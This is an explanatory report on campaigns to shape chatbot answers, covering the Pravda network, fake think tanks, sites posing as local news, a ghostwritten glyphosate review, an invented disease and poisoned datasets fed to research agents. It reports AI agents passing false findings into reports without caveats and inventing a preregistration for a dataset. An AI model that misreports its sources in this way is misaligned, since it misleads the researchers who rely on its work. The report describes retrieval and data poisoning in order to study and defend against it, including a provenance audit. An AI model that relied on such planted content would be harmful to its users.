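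An effect in a small language could also escape notice. In the Llama experiment, training on scripted news in simplified Chinese affected answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it, more than answers in Spanish or Russian. Developers who tested mainly in English could miss such a slant. So could anyone relying on a single overall score, such as the 94 per cent for political even-handedness that Anthropic reported for Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Developers could reduce the differences between languages by having chatbots translate questions internally, but Waight and colleagues observe that this would remove a visible symptom and leave the underlying influence in place. Translation might still help with science if the English evidence is better than the local evidence.

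### Narrow technical questions

Even in English, a company comes closest to a state's control over the available text when the question is narrow and technical. The manufacturer of an obscure industrial chemical may have carried out most of the safety tests and may employ or fund most of the people who write about them. If it withholds an unfavourable test, there may be no independent study to contradict the ones it publishes. It can then supply most of the text and hold back much of the opposing evidence without any power to censor other people.

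The text may still be too scarce to affect a model's weights, since the Llama experiment used thousands of articles. A company could generate that many cheaply, but a sudden flood of pages about a rarely discussed chemical would be easier to notice than a few journal reviews.

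## Websites built to be cited by chatbots

Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so a company's pages can reach users within days of publication, long before any developer trains a model on them. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have caught several publishers trying to exploit this. These publishers promoted governments and political candidates rather than products, but one of them, a fake think tank, worked much like an industry front group.

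### The Pravda network and the 33 per cent figure

The largest known attempt is the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin sites whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl. It started in April 2022 and had about 150 sites covering 49 countries by early 2025. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It only republishes material from other sources, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

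In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 per cent of cases and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 per cent. Nukta reported that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

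Seven weeks later, researchers from Manchester and Bern found a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

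### Why the two rates differ

The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims that mainstream journalists had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers to these cited a Pravda site. But five of the questions came from NewsGuard's own report. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among the 160 answers to those five, the rate would have been only 13 per cent.

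The prompts were also worded differently. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain its answer and list its sources. They describe NewsGuard's prompts as obscure and designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters.

The third difference is how the studies counted answers. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer against a chatbot only if it confirmed the false claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing claims that the chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. The breakdown in The Decoder lists flagged claims separately, so the accusation may be too strong. Outsiders can't check, because NewsGuard did not release its full set of questions or its scoring rules. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and some companies may have blocked Pravda sites after reading its report.

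Neither percentage measures how many false answers the network caused. In the later audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. It may have found the claims elsewhere or guessed.

The 5 per cent figure also excludes an outcome that would serve a doubt campaign. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, about a third presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports". This creates false balance between an invented story and its rebuttal. Alyukov and colleagues criticise these answers but, under their scoring rule, count them as not supporting disinformation.

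### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard and others describe the Pravda network's activity as "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims online so that they enter a model's training data or the search results a chatbot uses. Some direct evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

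Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the results better than grooming does. They reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions, whereas data voids would produce them only where reliable coverage was missing. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 of them in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to questions the researchers had modelled on specific Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, which an ordinary user would rarely ask.

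They also doubt that the network sets out to find data voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. They warn that Russian operations exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which is a reason to discount Dougan's boast.

The study is good evidence that flooding the web had not made these chatbots generally pro-Kremlin. It is weaker evidence against the grooming explanation, because a publisher can be trying to groom chatbots even if it is likely to succeed only where there are data voids. A network that publishes millions of articles on many subjects will fill some of those voids without aiming at them. The study also included only three broad questions, which is a small sample for concluding that broad questions are safe.

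The data void explanation is not very reassuring for contested science. Few people ask about laboratories in Armenia, but a worker or local official may well ask about an obscure solvent, and a manufacturer knows better than anyone which of its chemicals have little independent literature. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular questions this way, and that people can create data voids artificially.

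### A test made up of data voids

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. It collected 128 answers from each model on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral in 71 per cent.

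"Repeated" here includes answers that came with caveats. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and said that it had found reports only in Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. That is a fairly good answer, but it still counts as a repetition. Mistral answered yes, with no caveat. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

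A stricter count takes only the answers that presented the claim as true, which were 28 per cent of Claude's repetitions and 48 per cent of Mistral's. As a share of all 128 answers:

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20 per cent

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34 per cent

These are the figures to set beside the 5 per cent from the 2025 audit, since both count answers that endorse a false claim.

| Test | Questions | Repeated the claim | Endorsed the claim |
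|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 10 chatbots | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% | Not separately reported |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 4 chatbots | 3 broad, 10 narrow | Not counted | 5% |
| GDI, 2 models | Only topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% | 20% and 34% |

The higher rates fit the data void explanation, although GDI also tested different models, more than a year later. Its 128 answers may cover only 16 questions, if it asked each one eight times as it did with Volnoye.

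GDI suggests a partial remedy, an exclusion list of sites that hostile states are known to run. In a trial with Claude, the researchers blocked 191 sites and compared 34 pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers produced without the list, and for one of those produced with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, and GDI acknowledges that these numbers are too small to show a difference. One possible reason the list didn't make the answers measurably more accurate is that other websites had repeated the same claims, as happened with Chinese state wording in CulturaX.

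An exclusion list also works only on publishers that someone has already identified. It could cover a trade association or an exposed front group, but not a journal with one ghostwritten paper among hundreds of legitimate ones.

GDI's researchers noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so they had to read the text of its answers to work out which sources it had used. Tracking only a chatbot's links will therefore miss some of its sources.

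### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a website in the name of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports about Israel, Gaza and antisemitism. Reporters for The Guardian could find no legal entity by that name, no address and no named staff (*Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game AI for propaganda*, 2026). They counted 124 reports published between 6 and 14 August, 73 of them on 12 and 13 August, with more than 560,000 words in total. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing (*Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*). GPTZero classed 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence.

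All but one of the headlines open with a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports have footnotes and cite the World Bank, United Nations agencies and Amnesty International. According to The Guardian, 20 of them note that no court has reached a verdict on an accusation against Israel. In 55 reports, the site attributes casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events", a caveat it applies to both Israeli and Palestinian figures. The newspaper's reporters thought a reader would conclude that little about Gaza can be established.

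A fair account of an undecided legal question would include some of the same caveats, so the wording alone doesn't prove manipulation. The site also published material that conflicts with its sponsor's interests or has little to do with them. Responsible Statecraft found a report that called foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister has promoted that explanation. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World’s Banks?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's answers to 20 questions with Reddit posts, and reports that ChatGPT refuted the conspiracy theory every time. Tobacco companies likewise paid for some sound research, which made the rest of their output look more respectable.

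### What the filings show about price and intent

American law requires anyone working for a foreign government to influence the US public to register with the Department of Justice. Piro, a New York media production company, filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), which lists its client as the German arm of the advertising group Havas, acting for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The attached work order, dated 30 April 2026, is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production, $190,000 for strategy and writing, and $100,000 for measuring the results. The order does not mention chatbots or the Hanover Institute.

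A second order, dated 20 July, appears more closely connected to the website. The Jerusalem Post reports that it was worth $100,000 and covered research and editorial work for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. Two days later, Hai Tran registered as Piro's subcontractor for a flat fee of $50,000. Tran founded Res, which helps businesses get cited by chatbots, and The Guardian found Res's standard file for AI systems on an early version of the Hanover site.

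If the second order alone paid for the site, the 124 reports cost about $800 each. That is a guess, because the filings don't show how much of either order went to Hanover or whether Havas paid in full. The work order does not confirm Responsible Statecraft's statement that Piro has received $900,000.

Piro's website is more direct evidence of what the firm was selling, since it offers to write "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the firm was hired to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and to counter misinformation about Israel.

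Another Havas subcontractor, Clock Tower X, is run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. In its contract, the firm explicitly agreed to set up websites and write material for them that would produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Guardian found that Havas paid the firm $15 million between October 2025 and March 2026. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* puts the whole contract at $46.5 million. The contract targets chatbots' answers to users, rather than the sceptical news articles counted under the petroleum institute's 1998 plan.

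### Which chatbots used the Hanover site

Reporters got conflicting results. Politico, which broke the story, reported that ChatGPT had cited Hanover in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post asked several chatbots whether the Israeli army is the most moral in the world, a question that matches a Hanover headline. Perplexity relied heavily on the site, Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. In *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, Midlane found no Hanover citations in similar tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Midlane also attributes the original ChatGPT tests to Piro itself, but The Jerusalem Post does not.

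The evidence that Parscale's sites work is just as mixed. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale's team claimed success but would not release its data. When Axios searched ChatGPT using wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them.

These were spot checks of a few questions each, and a chatbot can cite different pages on different days. The checks show that Hanover's reports reached some answers, but not how often this happens.

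Unlike most industry front groups, Hanover names its sponsor. Every page carries a foreign-agent notice at the foot. After the first news stories, the site added a funding page, and the institute says it does not call itself independent or neutral. But a chatbot that summarises a report can easily omit the notice. When Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, raised this with Perplexity, the company replied that users could visit the site and judge it for themselves.

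News coverage protected users more than the notice did. When The Guardian's reporters asked ChatGPT for new research from the institute, it linked to four reports but warned of controversy over who funds the institute. The reporters had named the institute, and someone who asks only about Gaza might not see the warning. A front group that no reporter has investigated would not prompt one.

### The Ballot Brief

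Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a small website called the Ballot Brief gained far more influence over chatbots than any measured for Hanover. Ben Torres Ezrick, a longtime technology worker, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for the site, which he wanted both voters and chatbots to read. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. Ezrick's own data showed more than 680,000 references to the site by Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days.

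Claude at first tended to cite established non-profit voter guides, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests. The blogger Ben Werdmuller quotes this finding in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude and an army* (2026) and worries about a political slant, because Ezrick used to be chief marketing officer of the right-wing video service Rumble. The Post documented factual mistakes rather than slant. For example, the site merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. It also credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error.

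Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots and found many errors. These often came from websites that also appeared to be written by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to be supplied with trusted election information, but this did not prevent the errors.

The Ballot Brief is relevant because of its size. Thousands of candidates for minor offices have almost nothing written about them, so one person with AI agents could fill thousands of data voids at once. The same method would work for thousands of industrial chemicals. The Ballot Brief itself is not a doubt campaign, and nothing suggests that Ezrick hid a sponsor.

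### Candidate sites posing as local news

A second election case did involve concealment. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, covered sites that ChatGPT was citing as local news. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan. When Huo asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon.

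The Beacon belongs to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. Somebody set them all up on 15 September 2026 and registered all but one within eight minutes. NPR could not find out who did it. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement, as did one of the candidates the sites promote.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises a test by NPR. On 22 and 23 October, reporters put 37 questions about the candidates to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search, once each. ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 answers, including every answer about five city council candidates in Michigan. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. None of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results.

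Google had not always kept the sites out. In early October, VisionHeight found one of them on the first page of Google's results, above the established election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. Google says it detected a breach of its rules and acted quickly, and that its AI features rely on the same ranking systems as its search engine. OpenAI told NPR it acts when people report problems. Reporters then asked ChatGPT one of the questions five more times, and it cited the Beacon in every answer.

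### Why a citation is not evidence of training

In all these cases, the publisher was most likely to be cited when few reliable pages answered the user's question. The results also depended heavily on the chatbot. In the 2025 audit, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, and ChatGPT gave none. Copilot had reportedly adopted GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in that test, so the difference most likely came from how the two products search for and select pages, not from what their models had learned.

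The chatbots must have fetched pages from the newest sites when they answered, because the sites were too new to be in their training data. Even Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data is unusually recent, came out about three months after its knowledge cutoff. Politico's story on Hanover appeared eight days after the first reports, and ChatGPT cited the candidate sites less than six weeks after their registration.

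A false answer in the tests by NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, or GDI could come from a page the chatbot had just read, from the model's weights, or from both. Alyukov and colleagues deliberately chose chatbots with access to search engines, and GDI's models also searched the web. The Pravda network is old enough for some of its articles to be in training data, and commentators often assume that NewsGuard measured the effect of this. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* is one example, although NewsGuard's Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots.

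Responsible Statecraft writes that chatbots had been "successfully trained" on Parscale's websites. The firmest public evidence is The Guardian's finding that the seven sites appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July 2026 index. This makes them available for training, but doesn't show that any developer kept them in its training data. Cleveland-Stout considers training the more worrying route, because a model that repeats what it has learned gives no source for a user to check.

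Researchers could separate the effects of retrieval and training by asking the same questions with search on and off, and by comparing models trained before and after a site went online. A false claim that appeared only with search on would point to retrieval. If the newer model made the claim even without search, and the older model did not, that would be some evidence that training had changed the answer.

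## Ghostwritten papers, invented studies and altered datasets

A new website has no established reputation, and reporters exposed the Hanover Institute about a week after its first reports appeared. A scientific paper gains credibility from the journal that publishes it, and it can stay in the literature for decades before anyone asks who wrote it.

Journal papers also reach training corpora by many routes. Quality filters keep academic writing more often than press releases or news stories. Other scientists summarise a paper in their own reviews, officials cite it on agency web pages, and Wikipedia editors use it as a reference, so its conclusion ends up on many pages that the sponsor had no part in writing. If a journal later retracts the paper, formally withdrawing it from the scientific record, those pages stay as they were.

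Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, lists student essays and unreviewed drafts beside peer-reviewed research, so a paper can be easy to find without being in a good journal. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, from 2024, describes a search of Google Scholar for phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, such as "as of my last knowledge update". The researchers identified 139 papers whose writers had apparently used a chatbot without disclosing it. Only 19 were in journals that the main academic databases index. The 47 papers on health or the environment appeared at 102 web addresses, so a retraction by the original publisher would leave many copies in place. The search would miss any paper whose writers had removed such phrases.

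### The Roundup review and the Monsanto emails

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Roundup, a weedkiller made by Monsanto, and of its active ingredient, glyphosate. Its listed authors were Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of a Canadian consultancy, Cantox. They concluded that Roundup, under present and expected conditions of use, "does not pose a health risk to humans". They thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" but named none of them as an author.

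In 2017, a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, written while the company awaited a cancer assessment by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, executive William Heydens suggested that Monsanto "ghost-write" part of a new paper, according to KQED's *Emails Reveal Monsanto's Tactics to Defend Glyphosate Against Cancer Fears*. This would save money, because outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

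That sentence is a passing remark, written about 15 years after the event, and "so to speak" leaves open how much the three scientists did. But *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, published in Undark by Alexander Kaurov of Victoria University of Wellington and the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, describes other emails in which Monsanto employees congratulated one another on their work on the manuscript, including "writing" it. One employee hoped the review would become "the" reference on the safety of Roundup.

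Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that its scientists ghostwrote the review. It says their involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgements disclosed it properly. New York Medical College investigated Williams in 2017 and found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against putting one's name to ghostwritten work.

### Where the review's conclusion went

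Kaurov and Oreskes found that the review is among the most cited 0.1 per cent of academic works on glyphosate. The Web of Science database lists 614 papers that cite it, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The vast majority of papers that cite it do not mention its disputed origin.

Government bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also cited the review without a caveat after 2017. New Zealand's health service used it in 2024 guidelines for public health officers to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity. Earlier, in 2011, the Canadian Forest Service cited it in answer to a question about cancer and recommended reviews of this kind as "the most credible and reliable sources of information".

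Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides also cited the review. Kaurov and Oreskes found in the editing history that several editors had tried to add a note about the ghostwriting and that more senior editors had repeatedly kept it out. Defenders of the reference pointed out that the review had passed peer review and that no one had retracted it. A commenter on one discussion page described a safety meeting in southern France where a man quoted the Wikipedia article to farmers, telling them that glyphosate is less dangerous than table salt.

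Scientists disagree about how much the glyphosate review influenced regulators. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Ian Shaw of the University of Canterbury argues that it influenced a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's environmental regulator. That assessment cited the review and also found no cancer risk. Oliver Jones of RMIT University replies that regulators weigh many studies and do not depend on one paper. The citation shows that the review was used, but not that the decision would have been different without it.

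A language model is in a weaker position than a regulator, who can set a review aside and read the original studies. In the model's pretraining data, the review's conclusion recurs in papers, agency documents and encyclopaedia articles that look independent of one another. Deleting the review would not remove them.

### A retraction after 25 years

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review on 25 July 2025. The editors finished their investigation within a month. The retraction notice appeared online that November, and news coverage followed in December. Martin van den Berg, a co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that he had received no direct complaint before, and that the journal could have acted as early as 2017. For those eight years, Wikipedia's editors could point out that the review had not been retracted, although nobody had asked the journal to retract it.

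In the notice, van den Berg objected that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the review without being named, and that the listed authors may have received undisclosed payments. He also criticised the science. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that the review based its conclusion about cancer only on unpublished Monsanto studies and left out other available long-term studies. The notice does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The WHO agency considers it "probably carcinogenic", but most regulators disagree.

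Sixty-six researchers want the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue in an editorial that the evidence of ghostwriting is inconclusive, that nobody has refuted the review on its scientific merits, and that the retraction sets a precedent for "retroactive censorship". Their organiser, Christopher Borgert, is a pharmacologist and consultant whose clients have included Monsanto and Bayer. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), the interviewer asked what it would mean if Monsanto's staff had written the paper and the listed authors had only edited and signed it. Borgert said the staff should then probably have been listed as authors, but that it would not be ghostwriting because the acknowledgements named them.

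This case is less clear-cut than the tobacco industry's hidden funding, because a careful reader in 2000 could have seen from the acknowledgements that Monsanto had helped. But few readers would suspect from "significant contributions" to "discussions" that the company had drafted the text, and a model that learns the review's conclusion from a Wikipedia article does not get the acknowledgements with it.

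Van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction. Borgert withdrew the editorial from the first journal that accepted it and said in 2026 that another journal had provisionally accepted it.

### The inquiry into two more papers

The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating two more reviews that support glyphosate's safety, both in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. Larry Kier and David Kirkland wrote the 2013 review, and Helmut Greim led the 2015 one. Kaurov told Retraction Watch that these papers arguably matter more to regulation than the retracted one (*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026). The US Environmental Protection Agency cited both in 2018.

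The published evidence against these two papers is thinner. Heydens's email mentions Greim, Kier and Kirkland as scientists whose names Monsanto might add to a future paper. The email cannot have been a plan for Kier and Kirkland's review, which had already been published. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the review and cites its statement that the two authors alone were responsible for the text. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and notes that Greim's paper openly listed a Monsanto employee among its authors. It also objects that Jason MacLean, one of the people seeking retraction, has been a paid expert for plaintiffs suing over Roundup. The inquiry was still open in mid-June 2026.

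### What models know about retracted papers

A retraction can help a model's users only if the model connects it with the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three open models could do this for 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention on social media. Journals had retracted all the papers before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave the models, which had no web access, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether a journal had retracted it.

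| Model | Retracted papers it recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models recognised the same 14 papers and missed the same 125. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number of papers recognised by all three would have been less than one. The most likely explanation is that a few retractions received enough coverage for every model to learn about them. Even when the models recognised a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. Gemma correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity but gave data fabrication as a reason, which was not among the reasons in the journal's notice.

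The test may understate what the models had learned. The prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, as if they had been asked only about the text. A differently worded question might have revealed more. But a user who asks whether a weedkiller is safe doesn't mention retractions, and Thelwall cites a 2025 study, on which he was lead author, suggesting that models might never take retractions into account when answering such questions.

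The models were much better at recognising retracted papers when the text itself contained a warning. Thelwall also tested a large set of papers that he believed to be sound, but three had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models recognised these as retracted in eight of nine attempts. Copies saved before a paper was retracted don't have this label.

The models also could not find unreliable papers by reading them closely. When asked whether published papers contained "clear errors" of method, they flagged between 58 and nearly 100 per cent, depending on the model and the journal. That was too many for the warnings to help identify the bad ones.

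### A disease that never existed

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students how language models take in information. She and colleagues published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) about it. The condition supposedly involved sore eyes and darkened eyelids caused by blue light from screens.

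The preprints contained plenty of warnings that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the lying loser". In Scientific American's podcast episode *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said the text included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, a funding credit to a Sideshow Bob Foundation, and a statement that the entire paper was made up.

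The abstract made it much less obvious that the study was invented. *Bixonimania* (2024) opens by describing "a recently identified dermatological condition" and reports a randomised trial with 50 participants. The clearest flaw in the abstract is a technical one: the trial's "blue light" had a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Someone who read only the abstract could easily take it for ordinary research, and a filter that compares writing styles could easily fail to flag it.

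By April 2024 chatbots were repeating the invention, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays reporting by *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, the chatbot suggested bixonimania after it had gone through likelier causes, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and been told that the user spent a lot of time at a screen.

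Scientists then repeated the claims about bixonimania too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (November 2024), reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. The complaint is real, but one sentence in the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of it and cites a fake preprint. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the paper and retracted it in March 2026. The preprint server kept the study by Izgubljenovic and colleagues online for almost two years before withdrawing it on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

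Osmanovic Thunström thinks the *Cureus* citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, since a search would now return a peer-reviewed paper as well as the preprints, but she did not measure the effect.

### Retrieval is the likelier explanation

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result partly to Common Crawl, and so to training, but also mentions chatbots' access to live information. The answers from April 2024 probably came from retrieval. The first blog post went up in mid-March and the first preprint in late April, which left far too little time for a developer to collect the pages, train a model and release it. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and could look the word up.

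Some answers may not have drawn on any source, because a chatbot asked about bixonimania by name can call it intriguing and rare without any information about it. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that its answer drew on one of the pages, unless the user's question had already mentioned blue light.

Models that gave answers in 2025 could have learned about bixonimania in training, but four original pages are very few to learn from. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to change a model's behaviour. Nobody has reported asking the same model about bixonimania with search switched off.

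Bixonimania is a pure data void, because every page about it was false. The experiment shows that a campaign would need little text to introduce a new term, such as the name of an invented syndrome that could be blamed for a product's side effects.

### Altered data in the hands of honest scientists

Scientists increasingly hand whole research tasks to AI agents, which find data online, analyse them and write up the results. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) examines what happens if some of those data are false. The paper calls this indirect data poisoning, because the attacker has no contact with the scientist or the agent. The agent picks up the false data when it retrieves information for the task, not during its training. The paper warns that honest researchers would publish the false results, which a campaign could then cite as independent findings.

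The researchers prepared altered versions of public datasets on five subjects: immigration and fertility in Europe, discrimination in hiring, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. Each dataset had one version that contradicted the original finding and another that exaggerated it, with a misleading description. They kept the files in private repositories, but their software made these look public to the agents.

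They tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The prompts asked for research on a subject and did not mention any particular dataset. The number of runs was:

3 agents × 5 subjects × 2 versions × 3 prompts × 5 repeats = 450

The agents downloaded the altered data in 84.22 per cent of runs. In 49.56 per cent, false findings reached the statistics or conclusions of the final report without a caveat or warning. This rate was 62.0 per cent for Gemini, 55.3 per cent for Claude and 31.3 per cent for Codex. Data altered to contradict the original finding worked about as well as data altered to exaggerate it.

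The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs (6 per cent). In 23 of those, they attributed it to a mistake in method or reporting, so they recognised deliberate manipulation only four times. Prompts that asked for a critical analysis reduced false conclusions, largely because the agents downloaded or used the altered data less often. These prompts did not reliably make the agents better at recognising altered data.

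Some agents made the altered dataset look more trustworthy than its own description did. One reported that it came from a preregistered study, whose plan is published in advance, although nothing in the files suggested this. Others criticised the methods behind the genuine dataset after reading the altered one's description. Industry consultants had to reanalyse the beryllium study to weaken it, whereas here the scientist's own assistant undermined the genuine data.

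The topics probably made the attack easier. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five has a firm scientific consensus and that a model may have stronger expectations in medicine or the natural sciences. An altered dataset that appeared to show that cigarettes are harmless would contradict much of what the model had already learned. The researchers also told the agents to start with a search tool that covered the four sites hosting the files. They checked that the agents still had many other datasets to choose from, but a false dataset could be harder to find on the open web.

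### What the provenance audit caught

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences that any user could add to an agent's instructions. The first told the agent to behave as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second added an audit of each dataset's provenance, with five separate checks:

- whether credible papers cite the dataset
- whether other people appear to use it, judging by downloads and similar signs
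- whether simple statistics reveal impossible or suspicious values
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same subject
- whether someone may have altered it deliberately

They ran another 450 trials, 150 for each condition. The middle column below counts every trial in which false findings got into the report, even if the agent added a caveat or suspected an error.

| Instructions | Agent used the altered data | Attack succeeded fully or partly | Agent flagged a problem |
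|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Careful scientist | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Careful scientist and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the careful-scientist instruction alone, false findings still reached the report without a caveat or warning in 16.67 per cent of runs. With the audit, this never happened in 150 runs, a strong result, though statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. The agents still used the altered data in 60 of the audited runs, but false findings reached the report in only 13, each time with a caveat or a partial warning. The audit also led to advice against using genuine datasets in three cases, all because of real oddities in the numbers.

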